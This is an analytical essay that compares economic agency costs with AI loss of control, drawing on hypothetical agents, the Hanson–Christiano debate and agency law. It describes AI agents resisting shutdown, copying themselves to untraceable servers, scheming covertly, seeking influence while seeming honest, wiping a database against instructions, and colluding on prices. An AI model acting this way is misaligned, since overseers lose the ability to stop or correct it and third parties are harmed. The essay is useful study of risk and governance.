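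Owners who fear ruin will therefore pay to make a disaster less likely, but they gain nothing from making it smaller if it would still ruin them. Suppose the grid company faces a 1% chance of a $100 billion blackout and can buy either of two precautions, each costing $200,000. Better testing would halve the chance, which would save the owners $500,000 on average, so they would buy it. Circuit breakers between regions would leave the chance at 1% but limit the damage to $1 billion. This would save everyone else $990 million on average, about twice as much as the testing would. But the owners would lose their $100 million in either blackout, so they have no financial reason to buy the circuit breakers.

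## How loss of control differs from a high agency cost

Suppose the grid company's engineers notice the $100 billion blackout as it begins and switch the AI agent off within a minute. The power may stay off for weeks anyway, because burned-out transformers take time to replace. The owners still lose everything they had in the company and the households go without heating, but nobody has lost control of the agent. How much damage an agent does is a separate question from whether anyone can stop it, and writers on loss of control disagree about how much weight to give each.

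### Competing definitions

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They distinguish this from a system merely doing something its developer or user did not want. In their account, loss of control would require a system that can undermine human control, tends to do so, and has been deployed where it has the opportunity.

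The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for companies that develop general-purpose AI, sets a lower threshold for loss of control. It refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because of the "or", an owner who can shut a model down but cannot reliably direct it may already have lost control. The loss also need not be permanent, since the Code lists difficulty of reversal among the features that can contribute to a systemic risk but does not require it.

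*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) discusses a real case that meets only one of the two definitions. A coding agent wiped a company's entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The case meets the Code's definition because the user could not reliably direct the agent, but it does not meet the International AI Safety Report's because taking back control was easy. The playbook uses the report's 2025 edition, but the case does not meet the 2026 definition either.

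*The Missing Boundary* (2026) also lowers the threshold for loss of control. It defines an agent as out of control if it takes an action its operator did not authorize, the action changes something in the outside world, and no safeguard interrupts the change. Planning a forbidden action does not count, and neither does attempting one that a safeguard blocks. An engineer can check these conditions from records without guessing at the agent's intentions, but a single unauthorized payment of $5 would meet them if no safeguard stopped it.

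*Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes an AI policy practitioner who said loss of control remains "poorly defined to date", which seems fair. Here, as earlier in this report, the term means that nobody entitled to stop or correct the system is able to do so. This narrow sense is more useful for a comparison with agency cost. A definition that also covered a wiped database or a stray payment would mostly rename something economists already measure, because an owner can put a price on those as she can on any other bad decision by an agent.

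### Comparing the two ideas

Agency cost falls on the principal by definition, so harm to anyone else counts only if the firm has to pay for it. Loss of control is not defined by who is harmed. It might ruin the owner, injure strangers, or hurt nobody, at least for a while. Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues think it could end in human extinction, while others find such outcomes implausible.

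Economists measure agency cost in money, whereas loss of control is a condition, with some borderline cases. Stix and colleagues tried to estimate its cost in dollars. They reviewed 130 works and found 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough to estimate, with costs between $30 billion and $550 trillion. They wanted to rank these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), but for lack of better data, they used the same dollar estimate for both.

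They acknowledge that economic impact is an imperfect proxy. With one number on both axes, a huge harm that ended quickly looks the same as a huge harm that nobody could end, which is a serious problem for our question. The Flash Crash of 2010 erased about $1 trillion of stock market value in 15 minutes, and automated trading probably made it worse, according to *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025). Prices recovered most of the loss the same day.

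In Jensen and Meckling's theory, the owner tolerates agency cost by choice. She can dismiss a wasteful manager, and she keeps him only if finding and watching a replacement would cost her more. Once she has lost control of an agent, she can no longer choose whether to keep it.

Whether an owner can stop an agent depends partly on the losses that stopping it would cause. Suppose the grid company dismisses its engineers, and ten years later nobody remembers how to work the switches by hand. The agent's off switch still works, but pressing it would black out the country. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of dependence passive loss of control and concentrate on the active kind, in which the AI system undermines human control. *Signals in the Noise* describes a similar split between older writers, who thought of a threshold that a system either crosses or does not, and newer ones, who expect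 human influence to erode gradually. An owner who would lose only a day's revenue by switching the agent off is still in control, while one who would have to black out the country has largely lost it, though no exact amount of loss separates the two cases.

Both a high agency cost and a loss of control can leave permanent harm. A wrong dose from the prescription software can kill a patient even if the pharmacist switches the software off a second later. In a loss of control, control itself is hard to regain. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting a harm to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, which does not stand the fallen ones back up. In the blackout, the engineers stop the agent within a minute, but the harm keeps growing until the power returns weeks later, and some of it cannot be repaired.

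### Three agents that somebody could stop

A furniture maker with no debts would be worth $8 million with a perfect treasurer. Over one weekend, its AI treasurer pays $7.5 million to people who sent it forged invoices. On Monday the owner revokes its access to the bank, and the payments stop.

The agency cost is at least $7.5 million, or 94% of the most the owner could lose, and she will probably never recover the money. This is not loss of control, however, because the person entitled to stop the treasurer did so at the first attempt. The broader definitions might include it. Under the one in *The Missing Boundary*, that depends on whether the payments broke a limit the owner had set, although her loss is the same either way.

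In a second case, two cement makers tell their AI pricing agents to form a cartel. The agents obey and raise the price from $100 to $110 a ton. Each company sells a million tons a year, so each year buyers overpay by $20 million and each company's owners gain $10 million. The agents are doing what the owners want, so they cause no residual loss. Either owner could end the cartel with one instruction.

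The buyers have contracts with the cement makers, but the contracts don't protect them, because the harm is the price itself and the rivals who might have offered a lower one belong to the cartel. In this respect, the buyers are in the same position as outsiders.

Pricing software can produce much the same result without orders. Hadfield and Koh cite laboratory experiments and a study of German gas stations in which independent pricing algorithms set prices above the competitive level. One explanation is that the algorithms give up on some strategies too early and settle into a pattern with less competition. Owners may not know this is happening, and some may prefer not to find out, but they can still turn the software off.

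The third case is misuse. A flower wholesaler orders its AI agent to crash a competitor's ordering system in the week before Valentine's Day, and $2.5 million worth of the competitor's flowers rot. The party-supply firm's agent caused the same harm by accident, but this agent did what its principal asked. The wholesaler gains customers and could have called the attack off at any time. The EU Code likewise lists such attacks under "cyber offence", separately from loss of control.

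Sorting such cases by who loses gives four combinations:

| | Small harm to outsiders | Large harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Small loss to owners** | Candle holders: the owner loses $20,000, outsiders nothing | Cement cartel: the owners gain $20 million a year, buyers lose at least as much |
| **Large loss to owners** | AI treasurer: the owner loses $7.5 million of $8 million, outsiders nothing | National blackout: the owners lose $100 million, everyone else $99.9 billion |

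The table does not show whether anyone could stop the agent. That requires a separate test, which all four agents in the table pass, including the one that caused the blackout. An agent that fails the test could appear in any cell. Suppose a copy of the party-supply firm's purchasing agent ends up on a server that nobody can trace, and nobody can stop it from asking florists for the price of roses once an hour. The owner loses nothing and the florists lose almost nothing, so it belongs in the same cell as the candle-holder case.

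### An agent that outlasts its owner

A debt-collection company worth $3 million uses an AI agent to find debtors, call them and take their payments. The company goes bankrupt, its owners lose the $3 million, and a court appoints a trustee to wind it up. The trustee orders the agent to stop, closes the company's bank accounts and cancels its servers. But the agent has already copied itself to other servers, which it rents with money from the people it calls, many of whom owe nothing. Neither the trustee nor the police can find these servers or cut off the money.

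This fourth case must be loss of control, because everyone entitled to stop the agent has tried and failed. Bankruptcy alone would not make it so. A trustee may keep a bankrupt firm running for a while and could keep its AI agent running too, but the agent would still be under control if the trustee could switch it off. The owners lose $3 million in both situations, so their loss doesn't distinguish one from the other. Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagree in part about whether AI agents are at all likely to end up beyond anyone's control.

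Any of the first three cases would become loss of control with a similar addition. The treasurer could have locked the owner out of the bank account for good. The wholesaler could have told its agent to ignore all later orders, including the wholesaler's own. Bengio and colleagues mention that people could deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control, so misuse and loss of control can overlap.

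A human debt collector normally has to stop when the company fails. The trustee takes over the bank account and the phone lines, and nobody pays her, so she looks for another job. If she goes on collecting in the company's name, the police can identify her, find her and arrest her. Some fraudsters do carry on with money hidden abroad, but each is still one person who has to live somewhere.

Bankruptcy would stop most AI agents as well. Many run on a model that stays on its developer's servers, and the developer will close the firm's account when the bills go unpaid. The developer cannot cut off an agent this way if it uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. To keep running, that agent would still need computing power and a way to pay for it that the trustee cannot reach.

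The agent would also need hosts, banks and customers willing to deal with it. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents so far have no equivalent of the legal identities and official registration that people and companies have. If each agent had to be registered to an identified owner, a hosting company could check whether that owner was still in business. Hadfield and Koh also discuss making AI agents legal persons with their own assets, which courts could seize. Injured people could then claim those assets, but the agent might also still have money after its owner went bankrupt.

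In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers. In at least one laboratory study, though, a model had copied what the researchers presented as its own code and weights to new servers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) found two studies of self-copying with conflicting evidence and rated the evidence "speculative". It rated the evidence for loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the studies, not an estimate of probability. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, and newer models are considerably more capable.

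### Aligned with the operator or with society

The treasurer failed its owner, while the cement makers' agents served their owners but harmed outsiders. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) describe this difference using two terms. An AI system has "direct alignment" if its goals are consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to other people. It has "social alignment" if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

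One of their examples is Ted, who builds a program to screen job applicants. He removes race from the data to avoid racial bias, but the program infers it from names, addresses and schools and still makes biased choices. This is a failure of alignment with the operator. Another example is Mark, whose recommendation system keeps people on a social network for as long as possible. He learns that it is making users more politically polarized but doesn't change it. The system does what Mark wants but harms society. Because he could still change it, the system is not out of control, and neither is the cement cartel.

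Korinek and Balwit concede that nobody can write down everything society wants, so in practice an AI system can follow only a partial ranking of outcomes. Even a partial ranking would probably rule out price-fixing. Suppose the developer of a cement maker's pricing agent has trained it to refuse to join cartels, and the owner earns $10 million a year less than she would with an obedient agent. V* is defined for an agent that serves the owners perfectly, so her forgone profit counts as agency cost, even though the buyers are better off. If she switches to a more obedient agent, her agency cost falls but the harm to outsiders rises.

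Control is different from both kinds of alignment. Uuk and colleagues note that people may still be able to control a misaligned system through safety measures, though researchers dispute whether such measures can be strong enough for very capable systems. They also write that a system perfectly aligned with its developers will remain controllable. This is true if the developers want to be able to stop it, as they presumably do. It is less clear that a system aligned with society will remain controllable. An agent that runs hospital equipment might resist every attempt to switch it off because patients depend on it, and it would then be out of control even though its aims could be admirable.

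### Scheming as "agency loss"

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, propose including AI scheming in principal-agent theory. Scheming means that an AI system covertly pursues aims its principal does not share. They describe the result as "agency loss", the gap between the outcome the principal intended and what the system does. This is close to Jensen and Meckling's residual loss. The principal may be a person or another AI system that hands out subtasks.

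Rauba and colleagues sort scheming into two standard problems from economics. One is moral hazard, where an agent already at work secretly acts against its principal, like an employee who slacks off when nobody is looking. The other is adverse selection, where an agent hides what it is like until people trust and deploy it, like a seller who hides the defects of a used car. AI researchers call these "covert subversion" and "deferred subversion", but Rauba and colleagues think economics has made both terms unnecessary.

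The comparison explains why a principal cannot simply watch everything an agent does. The agent may have seen information that the principal has not, its internal calculations are hard to interpret, and checking its work can take longer than doing the work. The comparison also suggests remedies, such as a bonus for good results. In one example, a gold miner on a fixed wage slacks off, and the employer's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus, paid only if the miner finds $2,000 worth of gold rather than $500, makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the employer's expected profit to about $1,433.

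Agency loss measures only how far the outcome falls short of what the principal intended. The cement cartel's agency loss would be zero, because its owners got what they wanted. Agency loss would also be the same for the treasurer, which stopped on Monday, and for a treasurer that nobody could ever stop, if the owner lost the same amount in both cases.

The used-car comparison also fails at this point. A buyer who discovers that the car is defective can leave it in the garage, but someone who deploys a scheming AI agent may discover the scheming only when the agent no longer responds to orders. Similarly, the bonus works only while the miner wants the money and the employer decides who gets it. The trustee of the debt-collection company can't use money to influence an agent that already pays its own bills.

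## Does agency economics rule out an AI catastrophe?

In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson used principal-agent theory to cast doubt on Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). That essay describes two ways AI could lead to catastrophe, in which people lose control of AI systems without one powerful machine suddenly taking over.

### Proxies and influence-seekers

Christiano first observes that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. The same method does little to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick test shows whether he chose well.

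Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects measurable goals to crowd out the aims they stand for. Police forces would drive down reported crime, partly by suppressing complaints, and companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. People could correct such problems for a while. Eventually the corrections would become too complicated for humans to design, and the AI systems that designed them would also be pursuing something easy to measure. Meanwhile, many people would be getting richer, and there might be no clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Christiano notes that this would look much like corporate lobbying or the principal–agent problems of human institutions in the short term.

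His other story is about AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training searches through a huge number of possible behaviors and keeps those that score well. An influence-seeking system would score well too, because doing so helps it gain influence. Testing for honesty may only select the systems that are best at seeming honest. Influence-seeking systems would make themselves useful until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack set off a chain of failures from which people could not recover. People could also lose control without any visible disaster, if military leaders gave an order one day and found that the automated army ignored it.

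Christiano does not know how often training would produce influence-seekers, though he finds it very plausible that it would by default. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, he added that in his median outcome, people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Hanson's argument

*Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* treats all this as a prediction about agency. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

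1. AI systems that work for people are their agents, and Christiano is describing a failure of that relationship.
2. For the failure to be a catastrophe, the agents' rents and the principals' losses must grow so much faster than the benefits of AI that people end up worse off.
3. Rents and losses normally grow roughly in proportion to the activity.
4. Research on agency has not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Its models typically assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely smart, and the rents and losses are typically modest.
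5. Anyone who thinks AI agents will be radically different therefore has the burden of proof.

Suppose an agent produces $10 million a year and its principal loses $1 million of that to agency failures, which leaves her $9 million. If a more capable agent produces $100 million and the loss grows in proportion, she loses $10 million and keeps $90 million. She would be worse off than with the old agent only if the loss rose from 10% to more than 91% of what the agent produces.

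Hanson also asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He finds it far from obvious that the child would do worse by choosing a smarter adviser, or if all the available advisers became smarter, and he suspects the child would do better.

According to Hanson, research has found that agency problems become harder when principals and rival agents cannot see what an agent knows and does, when results are noisy, when an agent is hard to replace, and when agents can easily coordinate. It is unclear how AI compares with human employees on these factors. Copies of one model may coordinate more easily, but easy copying also makes any single agent easier to replace.

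The fourth step depends on what economists mean by a perfectly rational agent. Schumacher and Thysen, in *Equilibrium Contracts and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, write that the standard model assumes the agent knows the probable consequences of every available action. Such an agent picks the best action from a list the economist has written. The gold miner in Rauba and colleagues' example can work hard or slack off, and greater intelligence would not give him a third option. People who worry about very capable AI mostly worry that it would find options nobody had listed.

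### What ordinary rents can buy

In 2020 Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his stories imply enormous agency rents, and he said they do not. In his view, AI systems need only ordinary rents to become collectively richer and more influential. Humans, previously the only superpower, would then have a competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict.

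Suppose AI agents do $50 trillion worth of work a year and keep 2% of it for purposes of their own. Few employers would find 2% alarming, but after 20 years the agents would have accumulated $20 trillion, even without interest, and could spend it on computing power, political campaigns or weapons. Carlier and Davidson point out that agency models cover how much an agent can extract but not what it later does with the money. If an employee saves her wages, buys a gun and shoots her employer, the shooting does not count as agency rent.

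Christiano had earlier given Hanson a similar answer, which baffled Hanson. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, Hanson said he had thought agency failure was the whole point of Christiano's essay. He took Christiano's answer to mean that Christiano was worried about "wealth redistribution", which any large social change can bring, and he did not see why AI should bring more of it or bring it more suddenly. Carlier and Davidson agree that Hanson's original reading was reasonable, since the essay had not made clear that people might remain better off in absolute terms. Christiano's concern, however, was that the wealth and influence would go to systems that nobody could remove, whereas redistribution among people leaves people in charge.

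Hanson and Christiano also seem to have compared the future with different baselines. Christiano told the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021) that he often thinks about the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost, and he guessed that failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse. Humanity's potential resembles V* because people could become far richer than they are today and still fall well short of it. Hanson mainly disputed the claim that AI would leave people worse off than before. Christiano thinks that could happen too, but chiefly through conflict.

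It is uncertain whether AI agents would earn even ordinary rents. Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, asked Carlier and Davidson where the rents come from. If agents compete for the work, each should offer to do it for less until no rent is left. Dai also pointed to a model with imperfect monitoring in which the agent earns no rent. Carlier and Davidson had claimed that agents "will" get some rents, but then weakened this to say that AI agents "could".

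Rents can survive competition if the agent has no money to put up in advance. Suppose a job succeeds 80% of the time if a worker makes an effort that costs her $50, and 40% of the time if she doesn't. Her employer sees only whether the job succeeded, and pays her a bonus if it did. The smallest bonus that makes the effort worthwhile is $125. With effort, she earns $100 on average, which leaves $50 after the cost of the effort. Without effort, she also earns $50 on average. Either way she is $50 better off than without the job, and that $50 is her rent.

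A rival might offer to do the job for a $70 bonus. The employer should refuse, because the rival would gain an average of $28 by slacking off but only $6 by making the effort. Competition would remove the $50 rent if the workers could pay for the job in advance, but not if they are penniless.

An AI agent usually has no money, but it is unclear whether a bonus would motivate it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that incentive pay "has no purchase" on AI agents. Carlier and Davidson suggest that extra computing power could replace wages, at least for a system that wants it.

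Hanson and Christiano agree that capability alone would not make AI systems rich. Hanson compares them to slaves, whose earnings above subsistence went mostly to their owners. If AI agents earn no rents, the gains go to the people who own them. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Myerson (2026) considers this a danger in itself because it could concentrate power in a few hands.

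Carlier and Davidson infer that AI systems with little or no rent would probably have little influence over the future. This seems too quick, because an agent also acts with its principal's power. An AI system that relays an army's orders could block them, even if it has never earned any rent.

### When nobody can enforce the contract

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, answered the example of the rich child by citing real child rulers. Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and then probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator deposed him.

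Armstrong argues that economists mostly study agents in places with strong institutions, where courts or rivals punish anyone who goes too far, and that most of the research Hanson cites would be irrelevant without that protection. He leaves open whether institutions will restrain powerful AI agents, but says that we cannot count on them and that the question needs its own investigation.

Armstrong's examples come from a list of deposed child rulers, so they cannot show how often a clever adviser turns on a child. Advisers have also overthrown many adults, and one of Armstrong's readers objected that he should compare how often children and adults lost their thrones. If children did not lose theirs more often, the gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser may matter less than Armstrong supposes. The examples do show a kind of loss that rarely appears in the economic models. When a regent seizes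 the throne, the king loses the power to dismiss him, which is worse than being overcharged for advice.

Carlier and Davidson think enforcement is a smaller problem than Armstrong does. They argue that people who could not enforce contracts with AI agents would promptly notice and stop using them. This is plausible for agents that misbehave early and openly, but much less plausible for Christiano's influence-seekers, which behave well for as long as they benefit from it. The argument also doesn't apply to the debt-collection agent, which keeps running after everyone entitled to stop it has tried.

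Another reader thought Armstrong had taken the word "contract" too literally. On this view, people direct an AI system mainly by shaping its aims, and a system with the right aims doesn't need a court to enforce its promises. This argument assumes that training has produced the intended aims, which Christiano doubts.

### Actions the principal has not thought of

Carlier and Davidson also considered an older scenario, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a single AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than anyone else and pursues a badly specified goal to extremes. Agency theory should fit this scenario better than it fits Christiano's, because the harm occurs while the agent is doing its assigned task.

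They illustrate it with an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Someone asks a machine to reverse ocean acidification. The machine develops a catalyst that restores the water quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people slowly suffocate.

In most agency models, the agent cannot cause a catastrophe, because the principal knows every action open to the agent and would not reward a catastrophic one. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that it is easy to write a model in which the principal doesn't know every action. She rewards the agent for results, thinks of only one way to achieve them, and ends up rewarding another that kills everyone. Garrett suggested that economists may have seen little reason to study this result because it follows so directly from the assumptions. He warned against treating the lack of research as evidence that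 such a catastrophe cannot happen.

Standard models often also assume that the principal knows the agent's aims. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) calls it unrealistic to assume that she knows an AI system's bias, and models her as uncertain about both the system's alignment and its ability when she decides whether to delegate.

The models also seldom include a principal who is less capable than her agent. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers with a principal less rational than the agent. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a sophisticated company that exploits its customers' mistakes. Hanson said that models with limited principals and perfectly rational agents exist and do not show hugely higher rents. When a reader asked which ones, he linked to Google Scholar searches and three papers. The reader replied that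 the principal was at least as rational as the agent in all three. The research meant to support Hanson's claim therefore includes few cases like the rich child, the example that makes his argument intuitive.

Results from one model are also hard to apply to another. Carlier and Davidson quote a textbook, *Contract Theory*, which says that economists have found very few general results about the best form of contract when effort is hidden. The size of AI agents' rents will probably depend on the job, how well people can check the work, and how many other agents could do it.

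Hanson replied that critics often complain that economic theory depends on unproven assumptions, and that one could say the same of any theory in any field. He argued that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do. If models that ignore this were missing a large share of real agency problems, economists would have a good reason to build better ones. In his view, critics must therefore either argue that unawareness of AI is very different in kind or scale, or build the missing models themselves. He added that a model can be useful even if its conclusion follows directly from its assumptions, as is true of supply and demand. He also objected that he had never called the research strong evidence against high rents, and had only said where the burden of proof lay.

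Carlier and Davidson accepted part of this, agreeing that the Bostrom–Yudkowsky scenario requires unawareness on a very different scale from ordinary human cases and that this counts against it. But they think such unawareness follows fairly naturally from assuming a sudden and massive gap in intelligence. Hanson is right that simplified assumptions are not in general an objection to a theory, but in this dispute, assuming that the principal knows every action the agent could take rules out the danger from the start.

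Some economists and AI researchers have since started to build the kind of models Hanson asked for. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025), an agent's losses end when its task ends, while its principal may go on bearing the consequences. For example, an AI assistant may expect a dissatisfied user to end the conversation. Much like the grid company's owners once the company is ruined, the assistant then has nothing more to lose, but a very disruptive answer could harm the user for much longer. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models a whole economy in which prices discourage AI agents from diverting computing power, although no firm pays the full cost of the shared risk that such diversion creates.

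### What low agency costs leave out

Hanson's evidence is also limited because it covers what principals lose and agents gain, and neither includes most of the harm to outsiders. This limitation would remain even if every model had a naive principal and a brilliant agent.

Suppose 1,000 firms would each be worth $10 million with a perfect agent, and agency costs take 5% of that, or $500,000 per firm. Then one firm's AI agent does $50 billion of damage to outsiders and ruins the firm. Its owners can lose only the $10 million, so the average agency cost across all 1,000 firms rises to $509,500, or about 5.1% of the $10 million. An economist looking only at agency costs would hardly notice damage equal to five times the combined value of all the firms.

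The agent in this example may have gained nothing, so looking at agency rents would not help either. Showing that rents and losses grow in proportion to a firm's activity would also not help, because outsiders could still suffer a disaster even if the proportion were exact.

Hanson could answer that the principal in Christiano's stories is humanity as a whole. Humanity has no limited liability, and no people are outside it. If AI systems ruined everyone's future, the principal would lose enormously, so a theory that predicts modest losses would seem to count against that outcome.

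But the research is about employers, shareholders and other individual principals. Their combined losses do not equal humanity's loss, because they leave out the harm each agent did to everyone else. In the example, the 1,000 owners together lose $509.5 million, about 1% of the $50 billion. To support a claim about humanity, Hanson would need evidence about the total harm that agents cause, including industrial accidents, pollution and fraud against strangers.

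This removes one argument against an AI catastrophe but gives no reason to think one is likely. A firm with low agency costs may well be harmless to outsiders too.

### What remains of Hanson's case

Hanson's doubts about intelligence still have merit. A more capable agent can do more damage, but it can also foresee more of it. For example, a better grid agent might notice an approaching blackout that its predecessor would have caused. Anyone predicting disaster therefore has to explain why the agent's aims would be wrong or why nobody could restrain it, as Christiano and Armstrong try to do. Agency theory helps with both questions. Kolt counts it among the "robust analytic frameworks" for the challenges that AI agents raise.

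As Hanson argued, the burden of proof is also still on anyone who claims that AI agents will typically take most of what they produce from the people who employ them. Principals would normally stop using agents that left them worse off, provided they noticed and could still stop.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel suggested an argument against Christiano's story about proxies. Since the Industrial Revolution, people have relied on more proxies and pursued them harder, yet life has kept getting better. This is evidence about everyone's welfare, so the objection about outsiders does not apply to it. It is weaker evidence about a future in which people can no longer correct the proxies, because for most of that period they could.

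Hanson's advice to wait is out of date. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and he compared preparing for it to preparing for nuclear war in the year 1000. He thought useful work on such problems usually starts from concrete designs, and those designs now exist. Firms give AI agents access to bank accounts, and in the AISI test, agents acted against strangers on the internet.

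It is less clear how much rivalry among AI systems would protect people. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, suggested that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have a reason to police one another. He noted that the world could not easily recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this does not make it likely. Dai replied that in China's Warlord Era many military commanders seized power for themselves without much coordination. Ngo thought that AI systems would find it difficult to cause such a collapse against opposition from other systems if each had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country.

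## When a principal must answer in law for what an agent does

The grid company's owners lose $100 million in the blackout only because a court orders the company to pay. Without that order, the households would bear the whole loss, and the company might lose only some customers. Courts decide such claims mostly by rules that judges developed for human agents. One set of rules covers the contracts an agent makes, and another covers the damage it does to strangers.

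### Contracts and authority

A principal must honor a contract that its agent had authority to make. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarizes American common law on agency, and Kolt calls it the most authoritative text on the subject. It distinguishes actual from apparent authority.

An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act as it does. If the owner of the party-supply firm tells a human buyer to order 900 candle holders and he does, the firm must pay the glassmaker.

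An agent has apparent authority when something the principal said or did leads the other party to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. Suppose the owner privately forbids her buyer to spend more than $10,000 on one order, but gives him business cards with the title "head of purchasing". A glassmaker who knows nothing of the limit accepts his order for $36,000. The firm must pay, though the owner may be able to recover the money from the buyer.

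These rules protect people who deal with the agent, but they do little for the flower wholesaler, who never agreed to anything and had no beliefs about the purchasing agent's authority.

### Damage to strangers

The firm's van driver hits a pedestrian while delivering tableware. The firm must pay even if the owner chose the driver carefully and trained him well, because an employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment.

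If the driver instead takes the van without permission on a Sunday to move a friend's sofa, the firm is probably not vicariously liable for an accident. Under the Restatement, an employee leaves the scope of employment when he follows an independent course of conduct that he does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A driver who breaks the owner's rule against speeding to deliver on time is still within the scope of employment, because disobedience alone does not take him outside it.

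A principal can also be liable for its own carelessness, which lawyers call direct negligence. Suppose a court had suspended the driver's license for drunk driving, and the owner never checked it. The pedestrian can then claim that the firm itself was negligent, but must prove that a reasonable employer would have checked and that checking would have prevented the accident.

The pedestrian's position is weaker if the firm pays a haulage company to make its deliveries. The haulage company is an independent contractor, which decides for itself how to do the work, and a principal is usually not vicariously liable for a contractor's wrongs. The pedestrian must sue the haulage company, which may own little besides a mortgaged truck. The law makes exceptions for some kinds of work, such as blasting with explosives, but a business can often avoid liability by buying a service instead of hiring an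 employee.

### Why AI agents fit badly

Contracts are the simplest case. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form contracts even if no human reviewed their actions. A firm whose AI agent orders candle holders therefore has to pay for them, much as if the owner had placed the order herself.

Liability is harder to establish when an AI agent harms strangers. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for a legal wrong that someone else committed, but an AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot commit such a wrong, own property or be sued. Courts also have no established standard for reasonable purchasing software, as they do for a reasonable driver. The scope of employment depends on what the employee meant to do, and people disagree about whether software can mean to do anything.

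The outcome of the wholesaler's $2.5 million claim would therefore depend on how a court treated the purchasing agent. If the court treated it like an employee, the firm might be liable for the full sum even if the owner was not at fault, but the wholesaler would collect only the $500,000 that the firm has. If the court treated it like an independent contractor, the firm would probably owe nothing, and the wholesaler would have no contractor to sue instead. If the court treated it as a tool, like a van with bad brakes, the wholesaler would normally have to show that a person or company was at fault, perhaps the owner, who set no limit on the number of queries, or the developer who built the agent.

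It can also be unclear whose agent the software is. Suppose a traveler uses a booking agent on a travel website and asks for a room in a full hotel. The agent gets one by canceling a stranger's reservation. The traveler gave the order, the website deployed the agent and earned a commission, and another company developed the underlying model, so each can blame the other two.

### Air Canada's chatbot

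*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known case in which a company tried to blame its software. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. While looking for flights, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could apply for the reduction within 90 days after the ticket was issued. Air Canada did not give the reduction for completed trips, a rule stated on another page of its website, and it refused Moffatt's application.

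Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

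The tribunal found the airline itself negligent, so it did not need to decide whether a chatbot can be an agent in law. Its decision does not bind other courts. The case was also easier to decide than a stranger's claim would be. Moffatt was a customer, so the airline plainly owed a duty of care, and Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The tribunal did not have to consider what the chatbot's developer had done, because Moffatt had bought the ticket from Air Canada and sued only the airline.

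### Can agency law be extended?

Kolt thinks agency law and the economics of agency are useful for AI agents, but that their usual remedies may fail. In one of Kolt's examples, a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves unclear whether the agent may use any platform it likes, when it must report back, and whether it may pass work to other agents. A human agent would answer many of these questions from custom and common sense. The legal test of actual authority depends on such judgment because it is based on what the agent could reasonably believe.

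Principals usually control human agents by paying them for good results, watching them and taking them to court. Kolt doubts that these methods will work well on AI agents, which act at great speed and scale and make decisions that people cannot interpret. Kolt therefore argues for new technical and legal infrastructure, guided by principles that include "visibility" and liability. Liability depends on visibility, because the flower wholesaler cannot sue anyone until it finds out whose agent sent the queries.

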